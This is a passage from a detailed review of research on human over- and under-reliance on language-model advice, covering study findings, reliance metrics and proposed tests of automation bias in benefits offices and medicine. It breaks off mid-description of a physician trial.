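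In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed this doubt with an experiment on 604 online volunteers. They used the same kind of task but randomly varied both whether an answer was right and whether it contradicted itself. Agreement was 85.2% with consistent answers and 62.3% with contradictory ones. These figures combine right and wrong answers, so people who avoid contradictory answers may also reject some right ones. Contradictions are a useful warning only if they tend to occur with errors in the system the office uses. Staff can count how often the two occur together when they read the answers from the system's repeated-run test.

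Before answering, about three-quarters of the volunteers had watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Overall agreement with Theta was between 74% and 77% in every group. In an earlier experiment with the same videos, people who saw the "tool" version had reported more trust in the output than those who saw the "companion" version, but this difference in trust did not lead to a difference in reliance. Viewers of the "machine" video did behave differently in one respect, agreeing with only 57.0% of the contradictory answers.

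All of these contradictions were inside a single answer, where a careful reader can find them. A later section covers how people react to contradictions between runs.

### Longer and more persuasive answers

Readers seem to take length as a sign of quality, even though language models can write at any length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 online volunteers to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase about the model's confidence. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones.

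Long explanations did not help the volunteers tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a person gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The models' internal probabilities, which the volunteers did not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The volunteers' confidence also followed the model's wording, such as "I am not sure". This finding belongs with the later discussion of uncertainty displays.

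This matters for stochastic output because runs can differ in length as well as content. If two officers ask the same question about the same file and both get "yes", the one who gets the longer answer may feel surer without having better grounds. The experiment did not test this directly, but an office could test it with pairs of real runs that reach the same verdict but differ in length.

Persuasive wording had less effect than one might expect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 online volunteers short profiles of real people and asked them to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. One group saw only this prediction, and the others also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely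 persuasive style.

People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, even though they were shown after every case whether they had been right. The persuasive styles did not raise reliance further, and the extreme one may have put some readers off. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the four groups. In an exploratory analysis, much of the added reliance came from cases where the prediction was wrong, which would explain why following a fairly accurate system more often did not improve accuracy. An agency therefore has little reason to worry only about persuasive answers, because neutral explanations raised reliance at least as much.

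Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. People who saw only the answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. With the model's explanations, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the model's 60%.

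Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people had to infer a missing panel from a pattern. People who read the model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, although the differences between types of support were not statistically significant. Each group in these comparisons had only 20 people. Still, the contrast with Theta's factual questions may be because a law school question contains all the information needed to check the reasoning, while someone who doesn't know how much water skin contains can't find out by reading a confident paragraph about it. Similarly, a benefits officer can check a reason more easily if it quotes a letter in the file than if it cites a rule from memory.

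### Confidence in one's own first answer

Officers also compare the system's answer with their own. In a smaller study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They first chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer, and finally an explanation. They could change their minds at each stage, which let the researchers separate the effect of the answer from that of the explanation.

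The more confident people were at first, the less likely they were to switch to a conflicting AI answer. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). For someone with an even chance of switching at confidence 3, the chance would fall to about 37% at confidence 4 and 25% at confidence 5. The analysis was exploratory, but the odds ratio was fairly precise for such a small group.

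Relying on one's own confidence is reasonable if that confidence is accurate. Before seeing the AI's answer, these participants had an average confidence of 3.66 out of 5, but only 37.0% of their answers were right. Accuracy rose to 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer, still far below the AI's past accuracy, which was shown on screen as 76%. After they saw the explanations, accuracy was almost unchanged at 48.8%, while confidence rose to 3.81. An agency can repeat the three stages with its own cases to learn whether its officers are right more often when they are more confident. If they are not, telling them to trust their judgement when they feel sure would be bad advice.

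### Expertise in the field

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts rely on AI more appropriately, as might be expected because they can judge its answers. The participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, judged whether tutors' remarks to students counted as effective praise. They judged 20 remarks without AI, then a set of 20 with each of four displays of advice from GPT-4, in varying order. The advice was right 80% of the time.

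The tutors over-relied on the AI less than the Prolific group did, and under-relied on it more. The published averages for over-reliance are 66.0% for the tutors and 74.4% for the Prolific group, and those for under-reliance are 19.5% and 13.1%. However, these averages include the round without AI, when there was no advice to rely on. In the four rounds with advice, the tutors made the same mistake as the AI on about 70% of the remarks it got wrong, and the Prolific group did so on about 80%. On remarks that the AI got right, the tutors erred about 18% of the time and the Prolific group about 11%.

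In the round without AI, both groups misjudged slightly more than half of the remarks on which the AI would have been wrong, so much of what looks like over-reliance is mistakes people would have made anyway. Wrong advice raised the share they misjudged by about 18 points for the tutors and 26 for the Prolific group. An agency that counts how often its officers accept wrong answers should therefore include some cases without advice as a baseline.

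Across all five rounds, the tutors were right 71.2% of the time and the Prolific group 74.7%. The tutors' caution did not help them because the advice was usually right. If the advice had been right only half the time, the same habits would have put the tutors slightly ahead. This is weak evidence about experienced professionals, though. The tutors had professional training, but they were 22 years old on average and no more accurate than the Prolific group when working unaided. A veteran benefits officer may well have an advantage over people without that experience.

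### The institution behind the system

A benefits officer usually meets the system in the agency's own software, under the agency's logo, and a manager may have told them to use it. The officer could naturally treat this as a guarantee. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on AI advisers that organisations provide, including assistants for patients, employees and citizens, and found few direct studies of how users react to the advisers' errors. Most of the 18 studies in their table concern related situations, such as searching for a product or answering quiz questions. The reviewers describe the effect of a branded interface as understudied, so it is not yet known whether an official logo makes people less careful.

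An agency can test this by showing the same answers under its own name and under a neutral one. It should not expect a disclaimer to cancel any effect it finds. In one reviewed study, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. The organisation is also still responsible for the answers if it leaves users to check them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

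### When people see the system make a mistake

Much of the evidence so far suggests that people accept AI answers too readily, but an older line of research found the opposite. In the five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast real outcomes, such as how well business school students had done, based on their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and learned how accurate each one was. Others saw the results of human forecasts, of both kinds, or of neither. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a human's forecasts or the model's.

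The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every experiment, but people who had watched it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They compare this to a driver who forgives their own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS after it makes one. They also cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which experts in a field, much like the tutors, relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

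Later work has narrowed this finding. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people may react badly to errors because they expected too much accuracy at first and doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. If so, telling people the error rate honestly on the first day could prevent some of the disappointment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts slightly.

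Others doubt that the aversion is general. Tse et al. (2024) describe experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to other people's on tasks such as estimating weight and predicting the rank of songs. Logg and colleagues suggested that the apparent aversion may be a preference for one's own judgement over anyone else's advice. In the original aversion experiments, the human alternative was often the participant's own judgement. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, also found no systematic preference for human answers when people evaluated answers to economic questions.

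What participants could see helps reconcile these results. The business school forecasters learned the true result after each of 15 practice cases, while Theta's users never found out which answers were wrong. Benefits officers are usually closer to Theta's users, because most decisions are never appealed and an appeal may take months. They may accept too many of the AI's answers for a long time, then reject too many after one embarrassing error. The tutor experiment could not detect such a swing, because its designers made the first five pieces of advice in each round correct to keep participants from losing confidence.

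When a system's answers vary, officers can discover mistakes in a way that a fixed statistical model doesn't allow. If two runs on the same file give "yes" and "no", the officer knows that one of them is wrong without waiting for an appeal. The officer may then check the file or give up on the system, perhaps depending on whether anyone has told them to expect such disagreements.

### How far online volunteers resemble officials

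The researchers did not specifically recruit officials, analysts or operators for any of these experiments. The main results on explanations, sources, contradictions, length and persuasion come from more than 1,500 online volunteers. The algorithm aversion experiments used 921 people in a university laboratory, with average ages between 21 and 24, and 1,446 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only the 47 tutors were chosen for their occupation. The review by Blanchard and colleagues adds a few studies of people closer to professional work, including medical students and management consultants. Research on automation bias also covers medicine and national security, where experience with AI seems to matter.

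These differences could make officials rely on the system more or less than the volunteers did. Officials know the rules, have a file to check against and may have to defend the decision on appeal, which should make them more careful than a volunteer answering a question about skin. But they also have queues and targets, and their employer chose the system, which could make them rely on it more. Most of the volunteers did not open any sources, even though they had time to read them. An agency that can run only one short test could put links to the relevant pages of the file beside each answer and count how many officials open them on an ordinary working day.

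## Measuring whether people rely appropriately

An officer who accepts a correct answer may have checked it, or may accept everything the system gives. To tell these apart, an agency needs to know what the officer would have decided alone, what answer the system gave and which answer was correct.

### The judge-advisor task

In a judge-advisor task, a person answers a question, sees advice and then gives a final answer. Psychologists devised this task to study how people use one another's advice, and it is now the usual way to measure reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. In 20 of them, participants made their own decision before seeing the advice.

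On a yes/no question, a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of these, the advice matches the first answer. If an officer says "yes", sees "yes" and stays with "yes", nobody can tell whether the advice influenced the final answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore excludes those four combinations and uses the other four.

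| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person switches to right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person keeps a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Many studies use a wider definition of over-reliance that counts every acceptance of a wrong answer, even if the person would have given the same answer alone, as the tutors described earlier often would have. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies used this definition and ten used the narrower one. The other two kept all eight combinations and classified the influence of the advice as beneficial or detrimental. An agency comparing its results with published ones should check which definition the researchers used.

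Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the task may change how people treat the advice, because they work through each case before seeing it. Earlier research suggests that answering first reduces over-reliance. If officers normally open the system's answer before the file, the task may make them look more careful than they are.

### Two ratios and what a match rate hides

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the four outcomes in two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

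Suppose Office A has 20 officers who each judge ten closed claims, for a total of 200 judgements. The officer's first answer and the system's answer are both right on 110 of them and both wrong on 20. Only the system is right on 40, and only the officer on 30. The officers switch to the system's answer on 28 of the 40, so their relative AI reliance is 70%. They keep their own answer on 18 of the 30, so their relative self-reliance is 60%. Office B gets the same mix of cases but handles the disagreements differently. In both offices, nobody changes an answer that matches the system's.

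| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 28 of 40 (70%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Final answers that match the system's | 170 of 200 (85%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Final answers that are right | 156 of 200 (78%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

In both offices, 85% of final answers match the system's, and officers switched to the system's answer in 40 of 70 disagreements. But Office A is more accurate than its officers alone (70%) or the system alone (75%), while Office B gains nothing from the system because its officers follow wrong advice more readily than right advice. So neither the match rate nor the switching rate can show whether people relied appropriately. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 studies reported match rates and eight reported switching rates.

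The ratios also show when it is worth having a person decide. Compared with accepting every answer, Office A's officers gain 18 correct decisions by resisting wrong advice and lose 12 by resisting right advice, a net gain of six. Office B's officers gain ten and lose 20, a net loss of ten.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, get a single figure by dividing the rate at which people follow helpful advice by the rate at which they follow unhelpful advice. A result of 1 means that people follow both at the same rate. Office A scores 1.75 (70% divided by 40%) and Office B scores 0.75. Bo and colleagues used questions with five options, so a person could switch from one wrong answer to another, which they counted as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI were both wrong.

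An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at spotting errors. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but there was no evidence that explanations affected people differently when the advice was right than when it was wrong. With one of these forms of advice, for example, participants overrode wrong answers 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

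Schemmer and colleagues tested the two ratios with 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. These participants switched to correct advice in 38.9% of the relevant cases, compared with 29.6% for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They kept correct answers about as often as the others did (69.5% against 71.9%). The highlighted words seem to have reduced under-reliance without measurably increasing over-reliance.

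### Comparison with an ideal user

Nobody can score 100% on both ratios if some of the system's errors look exactly like its right answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal user who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. This user knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case, but not which of them is right this time.

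The 70 disagreements in the example might fall into two groups that officers can tell apart. In 40 of them, the system's reasons quote a document from the file, and the system is right on 32. In the other 30, the reasons cite only a general rule, and the system is right on eight. The ideal user follows the system in the first group and the officer's own answer in the second, and so gets 32 + 22 = 54 right. Always following the system would give 40 right answers, and always following the officer would give 30. Officers who tell the groups apart can therefore get up to 14 more answers right than they would under the better fixed policy.

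Office A's officers followed the system in 40 of the 70 disagreements, as often as the ideal user would, but got only 46 right because they followed it on the wrong claims. A third office, Office C, followed it in 55 of the disagreements and got 45 right. To diagnose the problem there, Guo and colleagues would compare Office C with an ideal user who had to follow the system 55 times. This user would follow it in all 40 cases with a quoted document and in 15 of the others, and would get 47 right on average.

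| Right answers in 70 disagreements | Office A | Office C |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 54 | 54 |
| Ideal user who follows the system as often as the officers do | 54 | 47 |
| Officers | 46 | 45 |
| Lost by relying too much or too little overall | 0 | 7 |
| Lost by failing to tell good advice from bad | 8 | 2 |

Guo and colleagues call these two losses reliance loss and discrimination loss, and express each as a share of what the ideal user gains over the better fixed policy. If R is the ideal user's score, R₀ the score of the better fixed policy, Rₘ the score of the ideal user who must follow the AI as often as real people do, and B the score of the real people, then:

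reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Office A has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 8/14, or 57%. Office C has a reliance loss of 50% and a discrimination loss of 14%. The two offices have almost the same accuracy but need different help. Telling Office C's officers how often the system is wrong might be enough, whereas Office A's officers need to learn which of the system's answers to doubt. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment can also give it more weight in the scores.

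This method changed the interpretation of some published experiments. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help people with law school admission questions because they made people rely on the AI too much. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it beat their results in every condition, so the task can hardly show whether people and AI do better together.

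The hardest part is working out what the ideal user could have known. Every benefits file is different, and an analyst who treats each one as its own kind of case will assume the ideal user knew every outcome in advance. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper estimate by treating each file separately and a lower one by grouping similar cases broadly. An agency with a few hundred judgements should use a few broad groups that officers can recognise. The method also assumes the person must choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it leaves out other options, such as phoning the employer.

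### Judging the rule as well as the outcome

The ratios are based on outcomes, which can be unfair to the people being assessed. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) asks whether seeing the best doctor in the world was inappropriate if the treatment fails. The two officers described earlier, who got opposite answers on copies of the same file, were in a similar position.

This kind of luck does not even out over a short test. Suppose each officer judges 20 claims, and each run has an 80% chance of being right. An officer will see four wrong answers on average, but about one in five officers will see two or fewer, and another one in five will see six or more. An officer who accepts every answer can therefore look careful if only two are wrong and careless if six are.

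An agency can remove much of this luck by scoring the rule an officer follows. It works out the rule from interviews or logs, then applies it to every stored run from the repeated-run test. On a claim where 16 of 20 stored runs are right, an officer who accepts any answer scores 80%, whichever run they happened to see. An officer who asks three times and takes the majority answer scores about 90%. But on a claim where four of the 20 runs are right, asking three times lowers the score from 20% to about 10%. The agency should therefore score each rule on an ordinary mix of claims.

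Fok and Weld discuss what such a rule can take into account. Someone who knows only the average accuracy of the person and the AI should always follow the more accurate one, and can't do better than its accuracy. Details of the case allow a more specific rule, just as experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The rule can also depend on what the AI recommends. If a system rarely approves a claim wrongly, an officer can accept its approvals and save their scrutiny for its refusals. When the AI's answers vary between runs, the rule can also use how much they agree.

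The ideal user in Guo and colleagues' method needs a similar adjustment, because their worked example assumes an AI that always gives the same advice on the same case. If officers saw one run, they should be compared with an ideal user who also saw one run and knows how often such answers are right. If officers could have asked again, the ideal user should be able to as well, with the extra time counted against the benefit of asking.

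People can rely on an AI appropriately and still make bad decisions, so an agency should report accuracy alongside reliance. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether an AI is right, which it is only 10% of the time. When it is wrong, they solve the problem themselves, which one does correctly 80% of the time and the other 50%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but their final accuracy is 82% and 55%.

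### Showing people different runs of one case

In most tests, a system's right and wrong answers come from different cases, and the ones it gets wrong are probably harder. If officers accept many wrong answers, they may be poor at examining answers, or those claims may be difficult for anyone. When a system's answers vary, the same claim can produce both a right answer and a wrong one, which makes it possible to separate these explanations. The design below is a proposal based on this reasoning, not an established test.

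The agency picks twelve claims on which the stored runs disagree and the right decision is known. For each claim, it draws one right run and one wrong run at random. Every officer judges four claims with the right run, four with the wrong run and four without advice, and the agency randomly assigns the claims to these conditions for each officer. Across officers, all twelve claims appear in every condition, so their difficulty cannot explain why officers accept more right runs than wrong ones.

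Suppose officers' decisions match 80% of the right runs and 50% of the wrong ones. This 30-point difference partly reflects what officers already know. If they are right 60% of the time without advice, they would match 60% of the right runs and 40% of the wrong ones even if they never saw the system's answers. Compared with their accuracy on the claims without advice, a right run raises accuracy by 20 points, from 60% to 80%, and a wrong run lowers it by 10 points, to 50%. If 80% of all runs on these claims are right, officers who use the system will decide correctly about 74% of the time (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%), which is better than working alone (60%) but worse than accepting every answer (80%). Forty officers would give 160 judgements in each condition, enough to estimate the 30-point difference to within about 10 points either way.

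A practical advantage of this design over the judge-advisor task is that nobody has to answer before seeing the system's answer, because the officers who work without advice provide the comparison. The test can therefore follow the normal order of work.

Bo and colleagues used part of this design. They gave 400 online participants two difficult law school admission questions and randomly assigned them right or wrong advice from GPT-4o on each one. Participants answered correctly 36.0% of the time before seeing the advice and 46.1% after. They would have reached 62.1% if they had answered correctly whenever either their first answer or the advice was right. But the researchers prepared the wrong advice for the experiment rather than taking it from ordinary repeated runs.

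Wrong answers that a model is told to give may be easier to spot than those it gives on its own. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, instructed language models to argue for assigned answers in conversation and found that the models struggled to defend some wrong positions coherently. An agency should therefore test people with wrong answers that its own system produced under normal conditions, chosen at random rather than for their absurdity.

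The test cannot cover claims that the system gets wrong every time, because there is no correct run to compare with the wrong ones. The agency should add some of these claims and report the results separately, because asking the system again will not help officers with them.

### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

Trust questionnaires are much easier to run than any of these tests, and some are well made. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes a three-item trust scale whose scores change with a system's trustworthiness and predict whether people intend to rely on it. But the review warns that a high or low trust score cannot by itself show good judgement.

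Trust scores are only loosely related to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings on a scale of trust and willingness to rely correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to give lower ratings. A course that gets officers to read the evidence could therefore lower trust scores while improving their decisions.

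People can also rely on a system they say they distrust. In interviews and think-aloud sessions reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI invented facts and was weak at mathematics. They still relied heavily on it, partly because they found it socially easier to consult than a human expert.

In the hotel review experiment, average trust was almost the same with highlighted words (4.40 out of 7) as without them (4.45), although participants who saw the highlighting switched to correct advice more often. Participants with more trust were slightly more likely to accept correct advice and slightly less likely to resist wrong advice. A rise in the average trust score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that people are relying on advice more or less appropriately.

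Trust ratings may still be useful for deciding when to offer help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests whether showing explanations only when a user's trust is low reduces under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance. An agency could likewise ask officers to rate their trust after each case to see where it drops, but it could not tell from the ratings whether the officers were right to doubt the system in those cases.

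### How much advice should be wrong, and how many cases to use

Researchers often make half the advice wrong so that they have enough errors to study. The hotel review AI was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose cases so that it was right on only half of them. Bo and colleagues also showed right and wrong advice equally often, and they caution that their results do not represent realistic performance with GPT-4o.

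Participants who notice so many errors may become warier than they would be of the real system. Whether they notice depends on feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the right answer after each conversation followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. People without feedback followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. An agency that includes extra wrong answers should therefore withhold the right answers until the test is over. Withholding them also matches the work of benefits officers, who seldom find out quickly whether a decision was right.

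Overall accuracy in such a test is a poor guide to accuracy at work, but the two ratios can help estimate it. Suppose Office A's officers are still right 70% of the time alone but get a new system that is right 90% of the time, and the officers and the system make errors independently. If the officers keep their ratios of 70% and 60%, their final accuracy will be about 86%. They would do worse than if they accepted every answer, even though they outperformed the old system. However, their ratios might change with the better system.

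A test with a realistic error rate needs many more cases. With the 90% system, an officer would be right and the system wrong in only 7% of judgements, so collecting 30 such cases would take about 430 judgements. Even 30 cases give only a rough estimate. Office A's relative self-reliance of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 78%, and its relative AI reliance of 70% has one of about 56% to 84%. These intervals are too narrow if some officers are consistently more careful than others, because judgements by the same person are then not independent. Bo and colleagues calculated from a pilot study that they needed about 200 answers per condition to detect the effect they were looking for.

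Scores for individual officers are even less certain. Each participant in the hotel review experiment saw eight pieces of wrong advice and was initially right on slightly more than half of all reviews, which leaves only four or five cases for measuring relative self-reliance. One different decision would change the score by 20 points or more. A short test can be used to compare groups or displays, but it should not be used to decide who may use the system. Seeding errors in daily work, which a later section covers, can build a longer record.

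Published results are also an uncertain guide to how an agency's own staff will behave. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people or online workers and that seven used a simulated AI. The studies averaged about 309 participants, far more than most offices employ. A small office can instead ask each officer to judge more claims, spread over several days so that tiredness doesn't affect the results.

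### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Most of these measures need a right answer, and some official decisions have none. For example, officers may disagree about whether a claimant's hardship justifies cancelling a debt, and no appeal or later event will settle it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance is harder to detect in areas without a clear benchmark, such as ethical judgements. According to Raees and Papangelis, researchers developed the existing measures mainly for tasks with fixed answers and have done little to adapt them to generative AI.

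For numerical decisions, an agency can at least measure influence. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes weight of advice, which records how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an officer would cancel £400 of a debt, the system suggests £600 and the officer settles on £500, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The weight does not measure whether the officer was right to move. How much reliance a test finds depends on how far people must move towards the advice for their answer to count. When Bo and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of beans in a jar, 79.7% of answers counted as reliance if any movement towards the advice was enough, 60.7% if people had to move more than halfway,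 and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost completely.

An agency can also check the reasons officers give. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. Two experienced colleagues could read the written reasons for each decision, without knowing what the system had advised, and judge whether the file supports those reasons. Even if they disagree about the debt, they may agree that a letter quoted in the decision does not exist.

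Showing officers different runs of the same case works here too, because it can measure the system's influence without needing a right answer. The agency selects files on which the system recommends cancelling the debt in some runs but not in others, and assigns the runs to officers at random. If 70% of officers cancel the debt after seeing a run that recommends it, and 40% do so after seeing one that doesn't, the outcome of about three in ten decisions depends on which run the officer saw.

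## Testing for automation bias in medicine, government and defence

Automation bias involves giving too little weight to other evidence, so a test for it needs cases that people can get right without the system. Researchers have run similar tests with radiologists, family doctors and civil servants, and with members of the public who had to identify military aircraft. In the medical experiments, wrong advice made doctors' decisions much worse. It is less clear whether people defer to machines more than they would to a colleague, and some of the same research suggests that they also fail to use good advice.

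### Setting up the test

An agency can test for automation bias with closed claims that a single document decides, such as a letter in which the former employer admits that wages went unpaid. It randomly assigns comparable officers to one of four versions of the same file. The first has no advice, the second has a correct answer from the system, the third has a deliberately wrong answer from the system, and the fourth attributes that same wrong answer to an experienced colleague. Because the claims are closed, the test harms no claimant. The agency should tell the officers afterwards which answers were false.

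The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

| What the officers saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No advice | 70% |
| Right answer from the system | 85% |
| Wrong answer from the system | 45% |
| Same wrong answer from a colleague | 50% |

Wrong answers from the system lowered the officers' accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with no advice. Without a no-advice group, the agency would have seen only the 40-point gap between accuracy with right answers and accuracy with wrong ones, and 15 of those points reflect the benefit of right answers. Wrong advice from a colleague also lowered accuracy by 20 points, so only the remaining five points suggest special deference to a machine.

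About 60 independent judgements per version would give the agency an 80% chance of detecting the 25-point loss. Detecting the five-point difference would take nearly 1,600. Few offices can collect that many, so they have to rely on published research for the comparison between machines and people.

The wrong answers should include omissions as well as bad recommendations. An officer can make a mistake by following a wrong recommendation to refuse, or by overlooking the employer's letter because the system's summary of the file left it out.

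### Radiologists and trainees

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, there was no real AI product, the first ten suggestions were all correct to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

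| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by 37 points when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told which radiologists would miss the errors.

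The experiment included no readings without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out, so the drops in the table combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The share of wrong suggestions was also far higher than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in routine screening.

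In a 2026 eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The study was small and had an unusually high number of errors, but it shows that people can do worse with a system that fails to flag a problem than with no system at all.

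Trainees may be more vulnerable. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. GPT-4 Turbo drafted the cases and two radiologists checked them. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a case, assigned it a BI-RADS category and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

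Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For malignant cases, the figures were 92.0% and 48.0%. Accuracy barely changed among residents in their last two years (90.7% and 89.3%), who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each group had only ten residents, and no group worked without an estimate, so it is impossible to tell how much sensible estimates helped and how much wrong ones harmed.

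In 19.4% of the cases where the residents categorised the images correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the next step that the estimate implied. An agency that asks officers only for their reading of the facts could miss this, so it should also ask what they would do.

Despite having less experience, the advanced residents resisted wrong advice much better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. This may be because the residents read the findings in plain words and only had to get the broad category right, whereas the radiologists had to judge images themselves. Half of the estimates shown to the residents were also wrong, often by a wide margin, and the advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong ones was 1 out of 5. As with the law school questions described earlier, people may resist bad advice more easily when they can check it against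 something definite.

### Physicians with AI training and the reply to their trial

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, a team in Lahore (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians who had studied AI would catch a chatbot's mistakes. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included critical evaluation of their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

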